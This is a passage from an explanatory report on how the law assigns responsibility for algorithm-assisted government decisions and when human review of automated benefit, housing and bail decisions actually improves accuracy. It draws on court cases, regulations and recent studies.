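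## Legal responsibility and the duty of human review

An official who can no longer decide a case without the software still signs the decision, and the law usually treats it as hers. Courts and legislatures have begun to work out how much she must do for the decision to count as hers.

### Why the law looks for a person

When a benefits officer refuses a claimant an emergency hardship payment, the claimant may want to know what authority the officer had to decide, why the claim was refused, and who else can review it. English law tends to answer these questions by finding a responsible person. The Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) explains in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that English public law developed without treating the state as a single legal actor. Judges controlled the government by controlling individual officials, who had to explain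 their decisions in court.

The officer's right to decide often comes from a statute that gives the power to a minister. Ministers cannot decide thousands of claims themselves, and in 1943 the Court of Appeal accepted that they need not. Carltona, a food company, had objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had ordered the requisition of its factory. The court held that the civil servant's decision counted in law as the minister's own, and that the minister answered for it to Parliament. In the lecture *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026), who heads the British civil service as Cabinet Secretary, called this the core principle under which the service still operates. She also asked what AI means for accountability.

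It is unsettled whether the Carltona principle covers software. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025) warns that agencies cannot assume it does. Even a statute that lets a minister delegate to another person may not let the minister delegate to a system. He sees little difficulty where an official actively decides with a system's help, but more where the official only supervises the system and takes no part in individual cases. Most statutes do not address the question, but Parliament can remove the doubt. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to make the minister's benefit decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation.

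In 2014 an Australian tax official typed some details into a template, and software produced a letter to a taxpayer called Pintarich that appeared to waive interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. After he paid, the tax office told him that nobody had decided to waive the interest. In 2018 the Federal Court agreed by two judges to one, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. Requiring a human to make the decision might be expected to protect citizens, but in this case it allowed the agency to disown its own letter.

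English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although many statutes do, and judges require reasons when withholding them would be unfair. In a case about how long certain prisoners must serve, the House of Lords said that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working". Judges also distrust reasons that officials first give after someone challenges a decision. An official who followed an opaque score may be able to give only reasons of this kind. Sales thinks judges should in principle be more willing to accept later explanations of automated decisions, but should examine them carefully when the responsible official cannot explain the result herself.

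A claimant who isn't given reasons hardly knows what to appeal against. Evidence is also hard to get. In judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions in court, English judges normally ask whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. They rarely order disclosure or hear witnesses. A claimant who suspects a fault in a model may need its code and an expert to interpret it, and has little time to find either. Charlotta Kronblad never obtained the code in her case about Gothenburg's school places. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions by public bodies in England and Wales. According to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, the commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising these decisions.

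### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on the last of these.

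The word "solely" seemed to let an agency avoid the rule by having an official approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A person who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. The company gave only an outline, and argued that it supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

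The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's production of the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could say it had not made a decision. The same reasoning fits an agency that buys risk scores from a supplier. It is less clear how the judgment applies when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision, though a court could then examine the whole process at once.

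Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act permits most automated decisions if the agency tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records in many disability claims. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

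Canada and the United States have set rules through instructions to their own agencies, which a claimant may find harder to enforce than a statute. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Departments rate each system's likely impact at one of four levels, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards, including testing, human oversight and a way to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive them in some circumstances.

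The EU's AI Act differs in that its duties apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. It classes many systems for assessing benefit or asylum claims as high-risk. Article 14, reproduced with its latest amendments in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, also requires agencies to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

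None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category that includes benefits and asylum. The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. By October only one of the harmonised standards was ready. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Agencies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

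### A score that staff follow 98 per cent of the time

Suppose the benefits office uses software to score 10,000 applications for hardship payments, and the software suggests refusing those with low scores. An officer signs every decision. Officers depart from the software's suggestion 200 times, so they follow it in 98 per cent of cases.

| Rule | Likely result for the hardship score |
|---|---|
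| EU data protection regulation | Automated if officers draw strongly on the score; the agency then needs a law that authorises this, with safeguards |
| EU AI Act | High-risk whoever decides, but the oversight duties start in December 2027 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Automated if the officers' part is not meaningful; usually allowed, with safeguards |
| Canada's directive | Covered whoever decides; the officer's required role depends on the impact level |
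| US memorandum of April 2025 | Covered if the score is a principal basis for the decision |

The 98 per cent agreement rate is not enough to determine whether the decision is automated under the EU or UK rule. If the software recommends paying 9,500 of 10,000 applicants and refusing 500, officers depart from its recommendations in 200 cases. If all 200 are payments to people it would have refused, officers are reversing 40 per cent of its refusals, and their review clearly matters. If all 200 are refusals of people it would have paid, every applicant with a low score is refused, which is very close to what the German court found about SCHUFA's scores. An agency that reports only its overall agreement rate cannot show a judge which of these is happening.

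To tell whether officers are rubber-stamping the software's suggestions, one has to look at what they do. Even 98 per cent agreement on refusals would not prove it, because a good model and a careful officer should usually agree. For example, an applicant with £3,000 in a joint account might write that she has left a violent partner and cannot get at the money, while the software suggests refusal because of the balance. An officer who reads her statement, telephones her and still refuses has made a decision, even if it is a poor one. If the officer sees only the score and the balance, signing the refusal adds no judgement to the software's suggestion.

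Sales suggests that an agency might have to show that the official had the authority and competence to change the result, considered all the relevant data, and did more than make a token gesture. An officer with four minutes for each file may have full formal authority but no time to find the statement about the joint account. A manager can also weaken her authority, for instance by demanding a written justification only when she departs from the score.

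Older rules of English law support the same conclusion. An official with discretion must not "fetter" it by applying a policy so rigidly that she refuses to listen to anyone with an unusual case. She may take advice but must not let the adviser dictate the decision. Sales concludes that in some discretionary decisions the law may allow AI only as an aid, for example to flag cases for closer attention. He adds that consistency has legal value, and that people can sometimes insist that an agency follow its own policy. So officers need to be able to notice when the score does not fit an applicant, but they need not depart from it now and then to prove their independence.

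In Britain, an automated refusal of the hardship payment could therefore comply with data protection law and still be unlawful. The 2025 Act permits automated refusals with safeguards, but it does not authorise the agency to let software exercise a discretion that Parliament gave to a minister. The agency would need a statute like the 1998 Act to do that.

### Green's case against oversight rules

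Ben Green, an American researcher who has run experiments on how people use risk scores, doubts that better definitions of meaningful review will help. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that ask people to oversee these algorithms. Green argues that the policies permit risky algorithms on condition that an official can correct them, although research suggests that people do this badly. The condition therefore gives false reassurance by making a faulty system look acceptable, and it shifts the blame for errors from those who bought or built the system to the official who failed to catch them.

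Much of the evidence on overrides supports the premise, including the finding that most bail judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm they overruled. Warnings do not seem to be an easy cure, since they did not make professionals in the European Commission's experiment less likely to follow a discriminatory AI. This raises doubts about the AI Act's requirement that developers make the people who oversee their systems aware of automation bias. The article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A software company cannot control how much time an officer gets for a review, for example. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring agencies to support their overseers, but it does not specify how much time is enough.

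The premise is not true everywhere, since Allegheny County's screeners caught many faulty scores. But they had other evidence to check the scores against, and Green is criticizing agencies that require review without finding out whether their staff can do it. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that people treat oversight as a panacea.

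Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all for a given kind of decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before it starts. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This would put the burden on people who can cancel a project, which an individual caseworker cannot do. The process would also be slow, and the agency's justification can become a formality, as can an officer's signature on a refusal.

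### Being heard, and knowing what to appeal

One reply to Green is that review has purposes other than accuracy. Sales argues that a hearing gives people the experience of being heard by another human being, as well as giving the official useful facts. He also objects that models predict people's behaviour from their own and others' past behaviour, and so take no account of their capacity to change. He thinks officials should remain as "safety-valves" for cases where the usual result would be unfair, especially in welfare and housing.

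The argument from dignity holds even if reviewers predict less accurately than the software, because the applicant who left her partner deserves a hearing whatever effect overrides have on average. But it does not justify the kind of review that Green criticises. An officer who signs a refusal in four minutes without reading the statement gives the applicant no hearing, and she may never learn that an officer was involved. The argument better supports a conversation before a refusal, or an appeal that a different official decides afresh, than a routine signature on every case.

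Appeals also help to correct mistakes, but only for people who can tell that a decision may be wrong. Sweden's employment service sent jobseekers software-written letters explaining its decisions. In *Too Far Away from the Job Market – Says Who?* (2024), the linguist Alexander Berman analysed the wording of these letters and found that it made the decisions hard for jobseekers to understand or contest.

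Suppose a letter tells a jobseeker that the main factors in the decision were the length of her unemployment, her education and where she lives. It does not say whether her education helped or hurt her, or how close she was to the threshold. She cannot tell whether to correct a record, send in a certificate or give up. Because the Swedish software put the length of unemployment first in every case, she might also spend her appeal disputing a factor that hardly affected the decision.

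The Court of Justice set a higher standard in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that people subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the jobseeker, that could mean being told that she would have got a place on the programme if she had been out of work for three months less. An agency whose caseworkers formally decide could argue that this right does not apply to it. What she can find out would then depend on the SCHUFA question of how strongly the caseworkers draw on the score.

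### Keeping responsibility with people

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) offer another reply in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, arguing that agencies can arrange their work so that the right people are held accountable for a system. They call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as able to bear it. They think these sinks result from design decisions, not from AI itself.

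One argument about legal responsibility starts from how a government department holds its staff to account. Officials follow orders and procedures they may dislike, and in return carry little blame if they comply. Responsibility passes up a chain to elected politicians. The chain works because each person in it cares about losing a job, a promotion or their liberty. Software cannot be held to account this way. A developer can make it respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove the response or delete its memory of them, so punishing it would be no different from repairing it or switching it off.

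The framework has three requirements. Agencies must keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. The people who use a system must be able to verify that it is working correctly. Agencies should introduce AI only where it does not make them worse at carrying out the law faithfully or providing long-term stability. The last requirement reflects a worry that a single system could replace the varied moral outlooks of many officials, some of whom would have questioned a bad instruction.

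The word "just" matters in the first requirement because, according to Schmitz and Bryson, the responsible person must have real room to choose as well as something to lose. Someone with something to lose but no real room to choose is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The officer with four minutes per file is in this position. On this view, she should answer for ignoring a statement she had time to read, and the manager who set the four-minute limit should answer for statements nobody could have read in that time.

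The framework accepts much of Green's complaint about blame but is more optimistic about checking. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials need not understand a model's inner workings, because they can compare its inputs with its outputs. Their example is a system that highlights disputed points in two documents, which a person can check by reading the originals. A single risk score cannot be checked this way, because an officer cannot tell from one jobseeker's case whether a 20 per cent chance of long-term unemployment was right. The agency, rather than the officer who signs the decision, has to compare many scores with what happened later.

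The EU's amending regulation makes it easier for agencies to check their systems for bias by letting them use sensitive personal data where strictly necessary. It mentions tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. An officer who handles one applicant at a time would be unlikely to notice that such a tool was rejecting one ethnic group too often.

Schmitz and Bryson argue for their framework without testing it in a trial, and nobody has shown that agencies which follow it make fewer mistakes. But the framework directs attention to decisions that case-by-case review does not change. In Robodebt, ministers and senior officials chose to use averaging and kept to that choice, which no official reviewing a single notice could have corrected.

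## Deciding when and how far to rely on a system

An agency makes its most important choices about a system before any caseworker sees its output. It must decide which tasks the software will complete, which the software will only advise on, what officials will see, who may overrule the software, and how to find its mistakes. The answers can differ within a single disability claim, because software can safely add up the points but letting it choose between two descriptors on patchy evidence is much riskier.

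Many agencies avoid these choices by having an official review everything. Sometimes the law requires this, but it can make decisions less accurate.

### A test for case-by-case review

Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the official catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the official wrongly overturns. Review removes a fraction e × d of all cases from the pile of mistakes and adds a fraction (1 − e) × f. So it raises accuracy only if

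e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 cases with a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. An official reviews the outputs, catching 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturning 3 per cent of the correct outputs. She corrects 20 of the 50 errors but creates about 28 new ones, so the office pays for the review and ends up with about 58 wrong decisions instead of 50.

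This official overturns only 3 per cent of the correct outputs. But correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so to fix more errors than she introduces, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. She is only about 13 times as likely. The table shows how the result changes with different figures.

| e | d | f | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Errors created |
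|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 20 | 28 |
| 10% | 40% | 3% | 40 | 27 |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 30 | 28 |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 20 | 19 |
| 2% | 20% | 3% | 4 | 29 |

The last row shows what an agency might get after buying a better system. Officials may find errors harder to catch when there are fewer of them, as *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found with face recognition. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but at the strictest setting the share of false matches that reviewers detected fell by more than half. Detection also varied between algorithms that were about equally accurate, so an agency has to test its own staff with the system it plans to use.

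The test so far gives every mistake equal weight. Suppose that the 1,000 outputs are proposed refusals of a hardship payment, that a wrongful refusal does £1,000 of harm, and that a wrongful payment costs £300. Correcting 20 refusals then prevents £20,000 of harm, while the 28 wrongful payments cost about £8,500, so review has a net benefit of about £11,500 before staff time. It is worth doing if it is quick enough, even though it increases the number of mistakes. At £30 an hour, ten minutes a case costs £5,000 and leaves a gain of about £6,500. Half an hour a case costs £15,000, which is more than the benefit, and the break-even point is about 23 minutes.

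If the outputs are proposed payments, the same official does far more harm than good. Her 20 corrections save £6,000, but she wrongly refuses about 28 people, at a cost of about £28,500. On these figures, the office should review only refusals.

A quick check may catch a good share of the errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 32 per cent of the planted errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine, which covered the whole draft. The paper assumed that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average if the chance of an error was above 4.5 per cent (27 minutes divided by 600). Human reviewers may search less well or get tired.

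### What to show officials, and when

If an official records her view before seeing the machine's output, the output cannot influence that initial view. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using such a view. In the usual arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides. In the alternative, a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The study simulated the alternative using more than 41,000 human judgements from earlier studies, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The alternative was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than AI advice.

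People who had already formed a view were reluctant to change it. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they accepted its advice only 34 per cent of the time, whereas a second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time. They were better than the second person at rejecting wrong advice (80 per cent against 47), but the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so their reluctance caused more errors than it prevented. Recording a view first therefore seems most useful if somebody else settles any disagreement with the AI.

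A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the people with AI advice would fail the review test. In every 100 cases, they corrected about 10 of the AI's errors and rejected about 14 of its correct answers. The tie-breaking arrangement corrected about 6 errors and rejected about 6 correct answers, so it did roughly as well as the AI alone. It also needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task, and the study did not test it in a working office.

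Another option is to show a prediction without a recommendation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, with no cut-off. Two models of similar accuracy gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants, and the researchers chose at random which model's score officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score.

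That is reassuring for applicants, because their chances did not depend on an arbitrary choice of model. But a score with so little effect on decisions is unlikely to improve them much. The experiment compared one score with another, so it could not show whether officers decided better with a score than without one. Admissions officers also had essays and references to read, whereas a bail judge has only a few minutes and may rely more heavily on a score.

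Some systems also report their confidence, which can mislead officials if it is least reliable when they most need it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 expert players with AI agents in a question-answering game. When players and AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was little better than chance as a guide. An agency should check stated confidence against known answers, specifically in cases where its staff disagree with the system.

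Showing officials where to look may help them more than giving them a confidence figure, which only suggests how carefully to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that supplied citations to help people review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. The citations let reviewers check the original documents. Reviewers with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25 per cent faster.

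Agencies can also require a reason for each override. This can help evaluators separate useful overrides from harmful ones, as Rambjer did with the Swedish employment service's records. But it also makes agreeing with the system less work than disagreeing. An agency could balance this by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where officials agreed. It should also compare overrides between groups of people, because there is evidence that Kentucky's judges overrode low risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

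### Sending doubtful cases to people

An agency can let the software decide the cases it is confident about and send the others to officials. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with members of the public, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

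| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People who see only one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

In the best design, the AI decided whenever its probability was below 33 or above 69 per cent. People did worse on those cases than if they had followed the AI, partly because they trusted their own information too much. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. But when the AI put the probability at 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time. Showing them the AI's probability in doubtful cases made almost no difference.

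The best division of work between people and AI may change when the model does. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would send far fewer statements to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Fact-checking may suit automation unusually well, however, because each statement had a known answer. To use the same method, an agency needs cases with known answers, and it has to redo the calculation when the supplier changes the model.

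Confidence is also a poor guide to errors that cannot be seen in the file. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated ways for American states to check food assistance claims before paying them. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. One approach uses risk scores to choose which claims staff should search for errors. In another, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip.

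In the simulation, getting the error rate below 6 per cent typically cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with risk scores and flags combined. Much of that difference comes from the simulation's assumptions. Staff take 5 minutes to check a flag, 80 per cent of flags point to real errors, and staff correct 80 per cent of the real errors they check, so each correction takes about 8 minutes. Searching one part of a claim takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time when there is an error. If one in five of the parts searched contained an error, each correction would take 100 minutes. No state has yet shown that a language model can flag errors as well as the simulation assumes.

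Flags alone brought only 19 of 27 states (counting Washington, DC) below the threshold, while the combination brought 26 below it. A model based on the file cannot detect a job the applicant never mentioned, but a risk score may still lead staff to ask about one.

Agencies need random audits to find out how many such errors they miss, although the audits themselves correct few of them. For food assistance, state administrators draw a random sample of recipient households every month, and state auditors interview them again and gather new information. An agency that automates some decisions should include them in its audits, because no official looks at them otherwise. About 450 randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate an error rate of 5 per cent to within two percentage points.

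### Rationing exceptions

Sometimes officials can make only a limited number of exceptions. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) modelled a caseworker who places homeless households. The standard rule gives a scarce place in transitional housing to the most vulnerable household, and the others go to an emergency shelter. The caseworker may see that a less vulnerable household would benefit more from the place, but can override the rule only a fixed number of times in a set period.

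The best policy is to use an override only if it gains more than the expected value of saving it. Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two weeks to go. Next week there is a 50 per cent chance that the rule will already make the best choice, a 25 per cent chance that an override would gain 4 points of welfare, and a 25 per cent chance that it would gain 6. Saving the override is therefore worth 2.5 points on average, so if an override would gain 4 points this week, she should use it.

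Now suppose next week's chances are 50 per cent for no gain, 45 per cent for a gain of 4, and 5 per cent for a gain of 100, perhaps because a family is in immediate danger. Saving the override is worth 6.8 points on average, so she should give up today's gain of 4. Multiplying every gain by ten would not change either decision. The model's central result is that the rate of overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their overall size. It is best to wait when gains are occasionally very large, and to use overrides early and routinely when gains are similar in size.

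Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there used their own judgement and had no algorithm to override, so the researchers reconstructed a standard rule by fitting a short decision tree to past placements, and counted departures from it as overrides. For each household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send someone to a shelter against the rule were about 5 per cent lower. The odds of an override of either kind were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

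The first result fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that caseworkers fill empty places. The second may be due to weekend staffing, and the researchers present it only as a description. The records do not show that caseworkers were saving overrides for later.

The model is useful where the shortage is real, as with housing. A caseworker could allocate a place better if she knew how often more urgent cases arrive. But an agency should not use the model to set a quota of overrides for benefits that people are legally entitled to. With a quota, a claimant whose file came up in December might lose money because officials had used up their overrides by November.

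### Discretion in city government

Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion within a city government and can increase both discretion and accountability. For example, a social worker with a good summary of a family's history can tailor help more closely, while managers can more easily see what she decided and why. Their five principles are that cities should give all staff the training and tools to use AI, loosen job classifications and union rules so that roles can change, manage data carefully, keep human judgement as the final authority, and involve residents in oversight.

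If no job description includes checking the system, a caseworker who finds a recurring fault may have nobody to report it to and no time to pursue it. The proposal on job rules addresses this problem, which discussions of oversight often miss. Goldsmith and Yang want cities to negotiate changes to job rules with unions so that flexibility does not undermine job security.

Goldsmith and Yang's principle of final human authority is harder to apply. If it means that an official must approve every output, it can increase mistakes, as the review test shows. But it could also mean that people set the rules, audit the results and can stop the system, which would still allow many individual decisions to be automated. The article is conceptual and tests neither version. Managers can also use their better view of what staff do to control them, and Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that staff who feel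 watched may trust the technology less.

### How much to automate

Supporters of more automation can point out that as systems improve, reviewers have fewer errors to find and more chances to change a correct decision to a wrong one. Software treats identical files identically, and correcting a fault corrects it for everyone. Officials who no longer spend time approving correct outputs in routine cases can do work that needs a person, such as talking to claimants. Goldsmith and Yang describe how the Swedish municipality of Mölndal automated routine eligibility checks so that caseworkers could concentrate on their clients.

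People who want officials to keep the decision can reply that agencies often do not know e, especially if they test a model against the same kind of past judgements it learned from. A tool may also be worse than the official, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found in the Dane County bail trial. And a caseworker may know facts about a client that the housing database does not record, such as a long time spent in jail. This can matter to a placement. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers in Los Angeles for *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), and one explained that a shared shelter can re-traumatise somebody with that history.

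Whether an agency should automate a decision or leave it to officials depends largely on whether it can discover its mistakes. It can check whether software added up an income correctly, so if the software does this better than staff, there is little reason to involve a person in every case. But some outcomes are hard to check, such as whether a family would have done better in another kind of housing. In these cases, a low measured error rate is weak evidence for automation, and officials' disagreements with the system may be the best sign of trouble. Keeping officials in charge is not automatically safer, though, because their mistakes are just as hard to discover.

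### Hard cases

An official may suspect an error but lack the time to investigate. One of the Los Angeles policymakers warned that case managers work quickly and under stress, so guidance can become "a suggestion or a preference that becomes a rule". An agency could let officials send such cases to a colleague without having to write a justification or miss a target. In the example of 1,000 cases, the official wanted to overturn 48 outputs, 20 of them rightly. Suppose a colleague spends half an hour on each of the 48, approves 18 of the 20 good overrides and blocks 23 of the 28 bad ones. This takes 24 extra hours and leaves 37 wrong decisions, compared with 50 for the system alone and 58 if all the official's overrides stood.

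Rare cases need to be handled differently, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when its training data contains few similar cases. An agency could send a case to an official if few past cases share its main features, or if the claimant says that the form does not fit their circumstances. The review test often has a different result for such cases, which an average over all claims would hide. If the system is wrong about 30 of 100 unusual claims, an official with the same skill as before will correct 12 errors and create about 2.

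Sometimes a system is better than most staff but not the best of them. If everybody may override it, the weaker officials will do more harm than the best ones can make up for. The agency could instead have its best officials decide the cases where a colleague and the system disagree. In Berger and colleagues' simulation, weaker decision-makers were 17 percentage points more accurate when a top performer settled their disagreements with the AI than when they received AI advice themselves. The agency would have to identify its top performers by testing them on cases with known answers, since seniority is an unreliable guide. It might also have too few of them. If a third of cases led to disagreement, an office with 1,000 cases a week would need top performers to decide about 330.

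Finally, some services have to continue when the system fails. Suppose software decides 900 of an agency's 1,000 daily claims and staff decide the other 100. A three-day failure leaves 2,700 claims undecided, which is 27 days of work for the staff. The agency should decide in advance which claims cannot wait, and write a simple rule for them that staff can apply by hand. For emergency payments, it might pay anyone who meets two or three basic conditions and correct mistakes later. It should also extend deadlines so that nobody loses a benefit because a form would not load. Staff will need regular practice at deciding claims without the software, or they may be too slow when it fails, or their knowledge may be out of date.

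A system that keeps running but gives wrong answers is more dangerous than one that stops, because claimants and staff may not notice the errors for months. The agency can set an error rate at which it will switch automation off, and name someone with the power to do so the same day. If that person must first get permission from the managers who promised the savings, the system will probably stay on too long.
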